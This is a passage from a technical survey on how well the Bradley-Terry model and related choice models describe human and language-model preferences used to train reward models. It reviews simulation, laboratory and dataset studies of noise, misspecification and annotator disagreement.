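The theory Sun and colleagues offer for their approach is weak at these noise levels. They prove a lower bound on how many pairs a model orders correctly, given how often it agrees with the labels, but the bound requires agreement above 85%. If 28% of the labels are wrong, no model can agree with more than 72% of new labels. Even with 5% wrong labels, the bound guarantees the correct order for at most about 11% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. The argument from wins is stronger, and with enough data it applies to a flexible model trained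 with either loss.

Sun and colleagues also had the simulated annotator compare responses to different prompts. Training on these comparisons gave better reward models than training on comparisons within a prompt, especially when the responses to a prompt were similar in quality. It is unclear whether human annotators would produce the same benefit. A reward model trained only on comparisons within prompts has an arbitrary zero point for each prompt, so a simulated annotator based on such a model would treat a difference between zero points as a preference.

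### RLHF and DPO with limited models

Most RLHF changes the language model's probabilities instead of picking the best of 500 responses. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, study what matters then. They measure a language model by its value, which is its average true reward minus a penalty $\lambda$ times its divergence from the original model. When the language model can express the policy that the learned reward $\hat r$ calls for, the reward model should minimise

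$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big((r^*(y)-r^*(y')) - (\hat r(y)-\hat r(y'))\big)^2\Big],$$

where $r^*$ is the true reward and the pairs come from the language model that $\hat r$ produces. A reward with the right order and the wrong gaps does badly on this measure. Ordinary training differs from it in two ways, because it matches probabilities instead of gaps and uses whatever pairs are in the dataset.

Shi and colleagues first assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation. People's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and the misspecification comes from limits on what the reward model or the language model can express. In their main example, two responses have a true reward of 1 and a third has a true reward of 0. The original model produces all three equally often, and the features place the bad response exactly halfway between the two good ones. A reward model limited to these features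 must give the bad response the average of the good responses' scores. A language model with the same limit can make the bad response rarer only by favouring one good response over the other. The next table gives the values for $\lambda = 0.1$.

| Reward model | Language model | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.959 | 0.959 |
| Unlimited | Limited | 0.890 | 0.667 |
| Limited | Unlimited | 0.667 | 0.959 |
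| Limited | Limited in the same way | 0.667 | 0.667 |

A value of 0.667 means training changed nothing. People prefer both good responses to the bad one equally strongly, so any limited fit that raises the score of one good response lowers the other's, and the best fit gives all three responses the same score. In the second row, RLHF uses the true rewards and puts nearly all the probability on one of the good responses. DPO has to fit the comparisons with the limited language model, so training leaves that model unchanged. This is similar to the earlier example in which DPO made a language model worse.

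The general results have the same pattern. RLHF is at least as good as DPO when only the language model is limited, and DPO is at least as good as RLHF when only the reward model is. If both models are limited in the same way, RLHF and DPO produce the same policy. In that case, online DPO, which collects comparisons of the current model's responses during training, can beat both methods. But in another example with a limited language model, it reached the same poor solution as ordinary DPO.

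If the reward model and the language model are both limited and one can express more than the other, either RLHF or DPO can do better. The results for this case show only that a difference exists, and some of the examples are artificial. In one, DPO does better even though the reward model can express more than the language model, but the two values differ by only about 0.000005. In another, RLHF does better with a reward class that contains a single reward function, so there is nothing to learn from the comparisons.

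Shi and colleagues find that RLHF has an advantage over DPO with finite data, even when neither model is misspecified. They consider responses of two tokens, where only $k$ of $d$ features matter to the reward for the first token. A reward model has to find those $k$ features. DPO also has to account for how the original model is likely to continue after the first token, which can involve all $d$. They prove that the squared error of DPO is at least of order $d/n$ for $n$ comparisons, while a reward model restricted to $k$ features achieves order $k\log d/n$. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, the second rate is about 14 times smaller, ignoring constants.

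The restricted estimator is impractical to compute in general. A practical version, which penalises the absolute size of the weights, has a guarantee of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. With the same numbers, this is better than $d/n$ only when there are fewer than about 14,500 comparisons. Without a restriction or penalty, both methods have the same proven upper bound of order $d/n$, so the proven advantage depends on making the reward model favour solutions with few features.

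The experiments used GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter language model, and a reward model of the same family as the true reward. Shi and colleagues trained on 10,000 prompts, evaluated on 2,000 and repeated each run with three seeds. They trained on exact choice probabilities to remove chance variation in the labels. They limited the language model by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. The results agreed with the theory when only one model was limited. When both were limited, the two methods differed, which Shi and colleagues attribute to a reward model that was too weak. When neither was limited, the advantage of RLHF over online DPO grew as they raised the scale of the true reward from 0.4 to 4.

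The experiment testing the finite-data claim used between 1,000 and 9,000 training comparisons from a preference dataset. The separate reward model did better than DPO's implicit one, especially with fewer comparisons. This supports the claim, but the experiment used GPT-2 Large, which is tiny by current standards.

### Large reward models in place of people

Some simulations replace people with a reward model, called the gold model, and train other reward models, called proxies, on its labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton popularised this design with a scaling study in 2022. They found that optimising a language model against a proxy first raises and then lowers the reward its outputs get from the gold model.

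In that study the response with the higher gold score always won. Such labels show only which response scored higher, since a gap of 0.1 and a gap of 3 produce the same label. Training on them keeps widening the gaps between the learned scores, so the sizes of those gaps depend on the network and on when training stops. Adding Bradley-Terry noise makes individual labels less reliable but gives the proxy information about the sizes of the gold-score gaps, because the lower-scoring response wins more often when the gap is small.

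*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) compares noisy and noise-free labels on a larger scale. The gold model has 70 billion parameters and the proxies have between 0.6 and 4 billion. Bradley-Terry noise changes 33.6% of the noisy labels. The number of comparisons, $M$, ranges from 600 to 300,000. A formula that depends on $M$ through $\sqrt{\log M}$ fits well for all proxy sizes and across optimisation methods, with and without noise. Over this range, $\sqrt{\log M}$ grows by only 40%, although $M$ grows 500-fold.

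If the gain in gold reward follows this term, more data keep helping, but very slowly. Although the formula has no plateau, the actual gain must eventually reach one, because a proxy cannot select better responses than the gold model. The slow growth is partly due to how the experiment adds data. Each prompt has 300 comparisons, so the range covers only 2 to 1,000 prompts. A dataset with 300,000 prompts and one comparison per prompt could give a different curve.

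A gold model may also favour proxies that resemble it. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studies language models that judge responses by generating a verdict, either directly or after reasoning. Its gold model has 32 billion parameters, gives verdicts directly, and learned from votes on stories posted on Reddit. The proxies belong to the same model family as the gold model and learn from the gold model's labels. The paper warns that part of the measured advantage of the direct judges could reflect their similarity to the gold model rather than agreement with people.

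The labels are also less noisy than human ones. Each label combines the gold model's judgements of a pair, corrected for presentation order, and the dataset keeps only pairs with a nonzero total. A pair is dropped if the gold model's preference reverses when the order changes, so the proxies are trained on few of the pairs where order matters most.

### What the choice of simulated annotator decides in advance

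Many simulations use the Bradley-Terry model because it is convenient. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) requires a process with a known true ranking, a single parameter for noise, and more errors between items of similar rank. The Bradley-Terry model with equally spaced scores and an adjustable sensitivity meets all three requirements, but so would Thurstone's model or the Cauchy link. The last requirement also excludes some plausible human behaviour, because two responses can be almost equally good and still easy to tell apart, for instance if one contains a small but obvious mistake.

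When labels come from a Bradley-Terry rule, the preference formula cannot be misspecified, however noisy they are. This applies to the experiments of Sun and colleagues, the exact results of Shi and colleagues, and the noisy labels in the 70-billion-parameter study. These simulations can show errors from limited networks, training methods and sample size, but not how much worse a reward model is because people do not choose as the formula assumes.

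Simulations with other choice rules can show this loss, but its size depends on the experimenter's settings. In the cyclic example, raising $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 4 increases the misspecification twentyfold, and the simulation provides no evidence about which value is closer to human behaviour. Finding a realistic value requires data on repeated choices by real people.

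## Laboratory studies of human choice

Psychologists and economists have recorded repeated choices for decades, mostly between gambles, payments on different dates, and products with a few listed features. Unlike answers from a language model, these options can be described completely by a few numbers, so an experimenter can put the same choice to hundreds of people. With 100 independent answers, the observed choice rate has a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. Researchers can then compare a preference model's predictions directly with the choice rates, almost as they could in a simulation.

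### The share of predictable variation that a model captures

A model may predict badly because it is wrong or because people are unpredictable. To separate the two, Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, define

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{E_{\text{naive}} - E_{\text{model}}}{E_{\text{naive}} - E_{\text{best}}}.$$

$E_{\text{naive}}$ is the expected error of a crude rule, such as giving each option a 50% chance. $E_{\text{model}}$ is the error of the best-fitting model. $E_{\text{best}}$, the irreducible noise, is the lowest error that any rule could reach with the same information.

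For the three responses with choice rates of 80%, 80% and 70%, the log loss is 0.693 for the 50% rule, 0.575 for the Bradley-Terry model and 0.537 for the true probabilities. The Bradley-Terry model therefore achieves 0.118 of the possible 0.156 reduction in log loss, a completeness of 76%. With squared error instead of log loss, the completeness is 81%.

Completeness also depends on which pairs people compare. If only 5% of the comparisons are between A and B and the rest are split equally between the other two pairs, completeness rises to 89%, even though the fitted model then ranks B above A.

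Fudenberg and colleagues applied the measure to 8,906 answers from 179 students in Zurich, who stated the certain payment they considered as good as each of 50 lotteries. The naive rule predicts that each answer will equal the lottery's average payout.

| Model | Mean squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Average payout | 103.8 | 0% |
| Expected utility | 99.7 | 11% |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 67.4 | 95% |
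| Best achievable (estimated) | 65.6 | 100% |

Expected utility theory allows the value of money to be nonlinear. Cumulative prospect theory also allows for people distorting probabilities and treating losses differently from gains. Most of its error of 67.4 is disagreement between students about the same lottery, which no model can predict from the lottery alone. On another task, in which people tried to imitate coin flips, the better of two published models was only 14% complete.

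### When the benchmark is short of data

$E_{\text{best}}$ is unknown, so Fudenberg and colleagues estimate it with a lookup table. For each problem, the table predicts the average answer in nine tenths of the data. They test it on the remaining tenth, and repeat the process until each tenth has been used for testing once. This works only when each problem has many answers. For other datasets, *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) describes training a flexible learner, such as a neural network or a random forest, and treating its error as the best achievable. If the learner has too little data, its own estimation error raises the estimate of $E_{\text{best}}$, which makes the economic model look more complete than it is.

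The coin-flip data show how large this bias can be. The task is to predict the eighth flip from the first seven, so the full table has 128 rows. Guessing has a squared error of 0.25, the better published model 0.2492 and the table 0.2441, which makes the model about 14% complete. When the table is estimated from a random 30% of the data, its error rises to 0.2479 and the same model would appear 38% complete. With 10% of the data, the table's error is 0.2592, worse than guessing.

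A table with $m$ training answers per row should have an error about $1 + 1/m$ times the irreducible error, and the results on the smaller samples follow this rule closely. The rule implies that even the full table's error is about 0.0016 above the irreducible error, and that the model's completeness is nearer 11% than 14%. Fudenberg and colleagues estimate the sampling error at less than 0.0001, but they infer it from how much the average error varies between test sets, which is a different quantity from this excess.

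The same bias would affect a preference dataset with few repeated comparisons. In the three-response example, an unrestricted model fitted to five comparisons per pair predicts no better than the Bradley-Terry model, so the estimated completeness would be about 100%. With 20 comparisons per pair, it would be 79%, still slightly above the true 76%.

### Models that could fit anything

High completeness means little if the model would have fitted any data equally well. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang therefore also measure restrictiveness in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020). They generate many random sets of answers that satisfy only basic requirements, such as a higher value for a better lottery. They fit the model to each set, divide its error by that of the naive rule, and average the ratios. The result is 0 for a model that fits every set perfectly and 1 for a model that never improves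 on the naive rule.

Cumulative prospect theory with three parameters has a restrictiveness of only 0.29. On average it removes 71% of the naive rule's error on invented answers, compared with 95% on real ones (its completeness), so much of its success comes from flexibility. A version with only the two parameters for distorted probabilities is 91% complete and has a restrictiveness of 0.49, which Fudenberg and colleagues take as a sign that the third parameter adds little. Expected utility is very restrictive, at 0.81, but only 18% complete on these lotteries, which include only gains.

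The restrictiveness of the Bradley-Terry model is easy to calculate on the log-odds scale. Suppose people compare every pair of $n$ responses, and the invented log-odds are independent draws from one normal distribution centred on zero. The scores can match $n-1$ of the $n(n-1)/2$ dimensions of the data, so the restrictiveness is

$$1 - \frac{2}{n}.$$

With ten responses per prompt, the restrictiveness is 0.8, so a good fit would be informative. With three, it is only 0.33, meaning that scores capture 67% of the squared log-odds even in random data, barely less than the 73% they capture in the example. With two responses and a free score for each, the restrictiveness is zero and the completeness is always 100%.

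A reward model's scores are not free parameters, and nobody can list all the functions its network might learn. *Could It Have Fit Anything?* (Fudenberg, Gao and You, 2026) extends the measure of restrictiveness to such models by running the whole training procedure on invented data. In its lottery experiment, a plain language-model completion and an agent that writes and runs code were almost equally complete, but the agent was substantially less restrictive. A developer could test a reward model the same way, by training it on invented choice probabilities.

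Completeness and restrictiveness often conflict, and then they do not determine which model to prefer. Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, combines fit and flexibility in one number by adding a penalty to the negative log-likelihood:

$$\text{penalty} = \ln \sum_{\text{possible datasets}} \big(\text{likelihood of the dataset under its own best fit}\big).$$

In a simulation, Cueva compared expected utility with a theory of distorted probabilities that also has two parameters but is much more flexible. When expected utility had generated the data, standard criteria that count parameters chose it only 48% of the time, while the new criterion chose it 99% of the time. For $N$ isolated pairs with one judgement each, free Bradley-Terry scores can give each of the $2^N$ possible datasets a likelihood of 1, so the new criterion's penalty is $N \ln 2$. This equals the loss from guessing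 50% every time, so the model scores no better than guessing despite its perfect fit.

### Equal gaps in value, unequal difficulty

The Bradley-Terry model says that two pairs with the same score gap have the same choice probability. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, argue that a choice is noisier when it requires people to weigh advantages against disadvantages. In their model,

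$$P(x \succ y) = G\!\left(\frac{v_x - v_y}{d(x,y)}\right), \qquad d(x,y) = \sum_k \big|\beta_k(x_k - y_k)\big|,$$

where $v$ is the value of an option, $x_k$ its level on feature $k$, $\beta_k$ the weight of that feature and $G$ an increasing function. The ratio is 1 if $x$ is at least as good as $y$ on every feature, and close to 0 if large advantages and disadvantages almost cancel.

Shubatt and Yang give an example with three phone plans. Plan X costs \$11 a month plus \$3.45 per gigabyte, plan X′ \$32 plus \$1.60, and plan Y \$10.95 plus \$4.45. For a customer who uses 11.35 gigabytes a month, X and X′ cost the same and are each \$11.30 cheaper than Y. X has cheaper data than Y and almost the same monthly fee, so the ratio is 0.99. X′ has much cheaper data than Y but a much higher fee, so the ratio is 0.21. Under their estimated two-parameter version of $G$, people would choose X over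 Y 91% of the time but X′ over Y only 68% of the time. The log-odds differ by a factor of three although the gap in value is the same.

Shubatt and Yang tested the idea on more than 66,000 choices between phone plans or streams of dated payments, with an average of 37 choices per problem, and on over a million lottery choices from existing data. In the phone experiment, participants chose for a customer with known data use and earned more for picking the cheaper plan, so they knew each plan's true value.

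| Completeness | Phone plans | Dated payments | Lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard value formula, logistic noise | 0% | 76% | 64% |
| Best behavioural value formula, logistic noise | 56% | 82% | 71% |
| Comparison-difficulty model | 70% | 99% | 90% |

The difficulty model is about as restrictive as the behavioural models in the middle row for phone plans (0.45 against 0.46) and dated payments (0.59 against 0.58), and more restrictive for lotteries (0.60 against 0.53). Its better results therefore do not come from extra flexibility.

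For lotteries, replacing expected utility with a richer theory of value adds 7 points of completeness, while keeping expected utility and changing the noise adds 26. This is strong evidence against a fixed logistic link between value and choice in these tasks. Comparison difficulty may not account for the whole gain, because $G$ also includes a rate of mistakes on obvious choices, estimated at 15% for lotteries, which the rival models lack. A logistic link with its own constant rate of mistakes might close part of the gap.

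Shubatt and Yang obtained more direct evidence by asking the same people some of the phone questions twice. About 5% of answers changed when one plan was better on nearly every feature, and over 20% changed when the trade-offs were largest. Once they accounted for the ratio, the size of the saving had no measurable effect on how often answers changed. Differences between people cannot explain this pattern, because each comparison is between two answers from the same person.

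The difficulty model and the Bradley-Terry model differ most over a series of improvements. Suppose an option improves on one feature at a time, and people choose each new version over the last 91% of the time. After five improvements, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the final version a 99.999% chance of being chosen over the original. The difficulty model still gives 91%, because the ratio is 1 in every comparison. Like the Bradley-Terry model, it cannot produce choice rates of 80% for A over B, 80% for B over C and 70% for A over C, because it satisfies moderate transitivity, which requires at least 80% for A over C. The three-response example must therefore be explained another way, such as by the mixture of rankings described earlier.

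### Cycles, noise and mixtures

The best-known laboratory evidence for cyclic preferences is Amos Tversky's 1969 study, *Intransitivity of Preferences*. He used five gambles whose chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell from \$5.00 to \$4.00. Neighbouring gambles differed by only 1/24 in probability, which was hard to see on the wheels that displayed it, so Tversky expected people to choose the larger prize. The difference in probability between the two extreme gambles was obvious, so he expected people to choose the one more likely to win, which would complete a cycle for anyone who had chosen the larger prize in each neighbouring pair.

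Tversky screened 18 students, kept the eight who seemed prone to intransitive choices, and showed them each pair of options 20 times. Most of the eight produced majority cycles in the predicted direction, and he concluded that their preferences were reliably intransitive. Because he selected the students this way, the study can show that cycles occur but not how common they are.

Noise alone can produce a cycle in observed majorities. Five gambles form ten pairs, and the ten majority choices can form 1,024 patterns, of which only 120 are transitive. Ignoring ties, someone who chose at random would therefore show at least one cycle 88% of the time. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed Tversky's data in 1985 with a test designed for hypotheses about order, and found a significant violation of weak transitivity for only one of the eight students.

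A real majority cycle can still come from transitive preferences that vary, between people or within one person over time. In 2011 Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober tested for this in *Transitivity of Preferences*. If every choice follows some transitive ranking, drawn at random each time, then

$$p_{AB} + p_{BC} - p_{AC} \le 1$$

for every three options. The reason is that at least a share $p_{AB} + p_{BC} - 1$ of the rankings must place A above B and B above C, and all of these place A above C. For up to five options these inequalities, applied to the options in every order, are also sufficient. Choice rates of 65% all the way around a cycle satisfy them, and 75% all the way around does not. Regenwetter and colleagues repeated the gamble experiment with 18 new participants and found that the inequalities fitted nearly all of them.

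The three-response example also satisfies the inequalities, since 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.7 is 0.9. Passing this test is therefore much weaker evidence than a good Bradley-Terry fit. With only three options, two thirds of all possible combinations of choice rates pass.

Michael Birnbaum objected that the test uses only choice rates and treats repeated choices as independent. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A half of the time, and has the reverse preferences the other half, has a choice rate of 50% for every pair, which satisfies every inequality. Detecting these cycles requires a record of which three choices the person made together. The experiments therefore give little evidence of stable cycles within one person, but they do not rule out cycles that change over time, and they do not support the stronger restrictions of the Bradley-Terry model.

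### Summed reward or regret

A model can also have the right link and score the wrong quantity. When people compare short clips of an agent's behaviour, developers usually assume that the log-odds equal the difference in the reward collected during each clip. Knox and colleagues tested an alternative in their 2022 paper *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. They define the regret of a clip as

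$$V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big),$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the reward that the best possible play would collect from state $s$ onwards. People who judge by regret prefer the clip with fewer mistakes, even if it collects less reward.

Suppose a delivery vehicle loses 1 point per move. In one clip it makes three moves towards its destination, and in another it makes three moves away from it. Both clips total −3 points, so the summed-reward model predicts an even split. The regret is 0 for the first clip and 6 for the second, because each wrong move loses a point and adds another move to the journey. With a logistic link and no rescaling, the regret model predicts that people choose the first clip 99.8% of the time.

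Knox and colleagues taught online participants a delivery game of this kind, including its scoring, and then had them compare three-move clips. Screening left 1,812 judgements from 50 people. On held-out judgements, the log loss was about 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret. The best achievable loss is unknown but cannot be higher than the regret model's, so summed reward was at most about 60% complete. Rewards learned with the regret model also led to better behaviour in the game.

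This result matters less for ordinary reward models. When people compare two complete responses to one prompt and the conversation ends there, the $V^*$ terms cancel, so the two models make the same predictions. Their predictions can differ when people compare partial conversations or single steps of an agent's work.

### How far the results extend to long texts

Annotators who follow written guidelines resemble the participants who chose phone plans for someone else, because both apply another person's standards and can make mistakes. Comparison difficulty plausibly affects annotators too, so they may choose a corrected draft over the original more reliably than over a different essay as good as the original. If so, a reward model would learn a larger score gap from pairs of similar drafts than from pairs of different essays with the same difference in quality.

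The size of this effect in text is unknown. The difficulty model needs a list of features and their weights, and the phone experiment supplied both. There is no agreed list of features for a long answer, readers weigh its qualities differently, and some will miss an error that others notice. People choosing between two lotteries can see everything relevant at a glance, so their choices reveal little about the mistakes people make when they skim or lack expertise.

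Completeness also depends on the problems tested. Fudenberg and colleagues applied the same model of how people play an unfamiliar game to several groups of games. The model was 68% complete on games in which no move was plainly inferior to another, and 97% complete on games in which one move had a clear advantage against a random opponent. Because completeness varies this much between simple games, the 90% for lotteries cannot be used as an estimate for essays.

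The experiments are more useful for showing which conditions change people's answers. Shubatt and Yang asked 151 people about lotteries such as a 94% chance of \$4.75 and a 19% chance of \$23.50. Most people chose the safer lottery in a direct comparison, but when they stated a cash value for each, the riskier lottery received the higher average. When they instead stated what chance of winning \$24 would be equally good, they valued the safer lottery more highly. Annotators could likewise order responses differently when rating them than when comparing two. Other experiments show that adding an option that is clearly worse than one of two others makes people choose the one it resembles more often. Pairs taken from a ranking of nine responses may therefore have different choice probabilities from the same pairs shown alone, even with the same annotators.

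## Preference datasets and trained reward models

The laboratory studies could tell noise from misfit because many people answered each question. Preference datasets for language models rarely allow this because usually at most one labeler judges each comparison, as Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) note in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*. Studies of real preference data therefore tend to measure a mixture of noise, estimation error and misspecification. The mixture depends on whether the study counts agreement, compares models or adds data.

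### Agreement and the best possible accuracy

Some developers do collect a second opinion on part of their data. The InstructGPT researchers reported in 2022 that their labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and that their reward model predicted those labelers' choices 72.4% of the time. It is tempting to conclude that the reward model was about as good as it could be, but agreement only gives a range for the best possible accuracy. Let $A$ be the share of comparisons on which two randomly chosen people agree. A model that knew every true choice probability would predict one person's choice with an accuracy between

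$$A \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}.$$

The lower limit applies if people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and the upper limit applies if they split in the same proportion on every pair. Agreement of 72.6% gives a range of 72.6% to 83.6%, so the InstructGPT model could have been close to the best possible accuracy or 11 points below it. Its accuracy fell to 69.6% on labelers whose choices were not in the training data, so it had also learned some preferences particular to its training labelers.

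A model can reach the best possible accuracy and still be misspecified. If people choose A over B 80% of the time, B over C 80% of the time and A over C 70% of the time, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model ranks the more popular response higher in every pair. Its accuracy is 76.7%, the highest any model could reach, but its predicted probabilities are off by 11.9 percentage points on every pair.

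Squared error is more useful here. If the true choice probability is $p$, two people disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, and a model that predicts $p$ has an expected squared error of $p(1-p)$. The irreducible squared error is therefore half the disagreement rate. In the three-response example, people disagree 35.3% of the time, so the irreducible error is 0.177. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry model has an error of 0.191, and the difference of 0.014 is misspecification. For a reward model trained on finite data, the difference combines misspecification, estimation error and optimisation shortfall. A developer can calculate it with only two judgements per pair, provided that the judgements come from different people and the pairs are typical of the test set.

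### Disagreement within and between people

People also disagree with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) collected preferences between chatbot answers that used stored information about the user. Ten participants returned three days later and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. By the formula above, the best possible prediction of a participant's next answer would be right between 68% and 80% of the time. The sample is small (the standard error is at least 5 points), but it suggests that a lot of the noise in this kind of data comes from annotators' own inconsistency. Because milder preferences were less consistent, the researchers tested their models only on pairs where the annotator had called one response "much better".

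*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows how to combine the two kinds of disagreement. It scores a choice of one response as +1, the other as −1, and no preference as 0. Each annotator has an average score on a given pair. The mean of these averages across annotators is $\mu$, and their variance $\tau$ measures persistent disagreement. The share of answers that would be "no preference", if annotators had that option, is $\alpha$.

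If each annotator gives a single forced choice, the data determine only $\mu$. Any values are possible that satisfy

$$\alpha \le 1-|\mu|, \qquad \tau \le 1-\alpha-\mu^2.$$

An even split could mean that everyone is torn, that there are two camps with firm and opposite views, or that nobody has a preference. If 70% choose one response, the share with no preference could still be anything from 0 to 60%. Letting annotators abstain reveals $\alpha$. Asking some of them the same question twice reveals $\tau$, because the rate at which two different people disagree, minus the rate at which one person's two answers differ, is exactly $\tau/2$.

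The pair A and B differs only in the worked example. Among the annotators who wanted either a worked example or courtesy, two different annotators disagree on this pair 39.8% of the time, and one annotator asked twice gives different answers 29.5% of the time. A developer would need about 330 repeats of each kind to detect this gap with 80% power. The repeats can be spread over many pairs, since the average gap then measures average persistent disagreement. The method assumes that the second answer is independent of the first once the annotator's views are fixed. Someone who remembers their first answer will seem more consistent than they are, which inflates $\tau$. Saravanan and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic data.

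Persistent disagreement measures how much a model could gain by knowing who the annotator is. In squared error, the gain is $\tau/4$, or 0.051 for A and B. Persistent disagreement is not misspecification by itself, since the Bradley-Terry model fits any single pair perfectly. As with the log loss earlier, whether this gain counts as noise or misspecification depends on how the true choice process is defined.

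### Why single choices do not reveal types of annotator

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) proves that fitting several reward functions to the pooled data cannot, in general, identify the camps when each person makes one choice between two responses, even with unlimited people. Its example is a population in which half have some set of preferences and the other half have exactly the opposite ones. The pooled choice rate is then 50% for every pair, whatever the preferences are.

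Suppose the responses are short, medium and long. Half of the annotators gain 3 points of reward for each step up in length and the rest lose 3. If they compare two responses at a time, their pooled choices split evenly, as if nobody cared about length. If they pick the best of all three, they choose the medium response only 4.7% of the time and each of the others 47.6%, whereas indifferent people would choose each a third of the time. Chidambaram and colleagues use a 2012 result from econometrics to show that one choice among three responses per person is enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences. This requires rewards to be linear, responses to vary enough and each person's choices to follow the logit formula. Laboratory experiments have found that adding a third option can change how people choose between the other two, which would violate that formula.

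Recording who made each choice is another solution. Chidambaram and colleagues say that any finite number of binary choices per person is insufficient, but their proof covers only the case of one choice per person. Two choices per person are enough to distinguish the populations in this example, because people with strong views on length give the same answer to a repeated question 91% of the time, and indifferent people 50% of the time.

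Comparisons also cannot identify how noisy people's judgments are on a particular prompt. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) models choices as depending on the reward gap divided by a noise level that varies by prompt. Only this ratio affects the choice, so the Bradley-Terry model fits perfectly within each prompt. The learned gaps are too small on prompts that people find hard to judge, and no comparison between responses to one prompt can show this.

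### Hidden context

Annotator type is one example of what Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call hidden context, meaning anything that affects a choice but is not an input to the reward model. Their main theorem, used earlier, is that a Bradley-Terry fit to pooled comparisons gives the Borda ranking when every pair is equally common and each response's score is fitted freely. They also prove that this ranking matches the ranking by average utility if the hidden variation is independent and has the same suitable distribution for every response. Otherwise the two rankings can differ, and no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the ranking by average utility.

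Their remedy is a model that predicts a distribution of scores for each response. In one version the distribution is normal, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the probability of choosing $a$ over $b$ is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right).$$

The other version assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues summarise the result with $r^2$, the share of all variation in scores that comes from differences between the responses' mean scores. A low value suggests that the scores depend heavily on information the model is not given.

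They tested this on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They also measured how often an ordinary Bradley-Terry model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to defeat a chatbot's safeguards.

| Training comparisons | $r^2$, normal version | $r^2$, evenly spaced version | Ordinary model prefers the jailbroken answer | Ordinary model's accuracy on helpfulness |
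|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 | 25.1% | 68.2% |

In both versions, $r^2$ is lowest for the combined data, so both detected the mixture without any information about it. The absolute values are hard to interpret because the two versions give 0.89 and 0.63 for the same comparisons. Ordinary noise also lowers $r^2$. If people follow Thurstone's model exactly and the noise in each judgement is as large as the spread of true scores, $r^2$ is 0.5 even with no misspecification.

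The predicted distributions can also be used to rank answers by the first percentile of their predicted scores, which penalises any answer that some annotators might rate very badly. With the evenly spaced version, this cut the jailbreak rate from 32.1% to 13.4% and left accuracy on helpfulness at 66.2%. These 2023 results come from a dataset whose two halves had different instructions, and hidden context that no one planned is probably harder to detect.

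### Cycles

Cycles, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, seem like more direct evidence against the Bradley-Terry model. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers to questions, counts how often language models acting as judges produce cycles. The rate was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. The paper treats a set of three answers as untestable if one answer wins both of its comparisons, because the third comparison cannot then create a cycle.

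Noise also produces cycles, so these rates do not show misspecification. A judge who follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with neighbouring answers 1 point apart, produces a cycle in 12.7% of all sets of three. Leaving out the untestable sets would raise that percentage. A judge with a higher rate may be noisier or have seen answers of more similar quality.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, deal with noise by repeating the questions. They asked seven open-weight language models to choose between every pair of 50 items on each of four topics: jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. They presented each pair in both orders and under four wordings, and repeated each version several times. They measured how far the choice rates violated strong transitivity, then simulated how large the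 violation would be if each item had one score and the link could be any increasing curve. The observed violations were larger than the simulated ones in nearly all cases, and remained significant within a single wording and order. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

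Chawla and colleagues suggest that each language model switches between several consistent rankings. They fit a mixture in which the model uses ranking $k$ with probability $\pi_k$, then chooses at random with probability $\alpha_k$ and otherwise follows Bradley-Terry. The fit for GPT-OSS 20B needed the equivalent of 3.9 equally common rankings for the moral dilemmas and 2.0 for the jokes. But the fits for eight of the 28 combinations of model and topic needed only one ranking, including three of the four for Google's Gemma 4 31B, so the mixture does not explain the violations in those cases. The fit for Qwen 2.5 14B needed the equivalent of 4.5 rankings for half-lives, which seems more likely to reflect patchy knowledge than competing values because half-lives are a matter of fact.

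The study is good evidence that the Bradley-Terry model is misspecified for these language models, which matters when developers use language models in place of human annotators. Evidence about people is more limited, because few datasets contain repeated human judgements of all three pairs. Human answers to the moral dilemmas needed 2.6 rankings, but they came from a crowd, so pooling different people's answers could explain the result.

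### Gains from more general models

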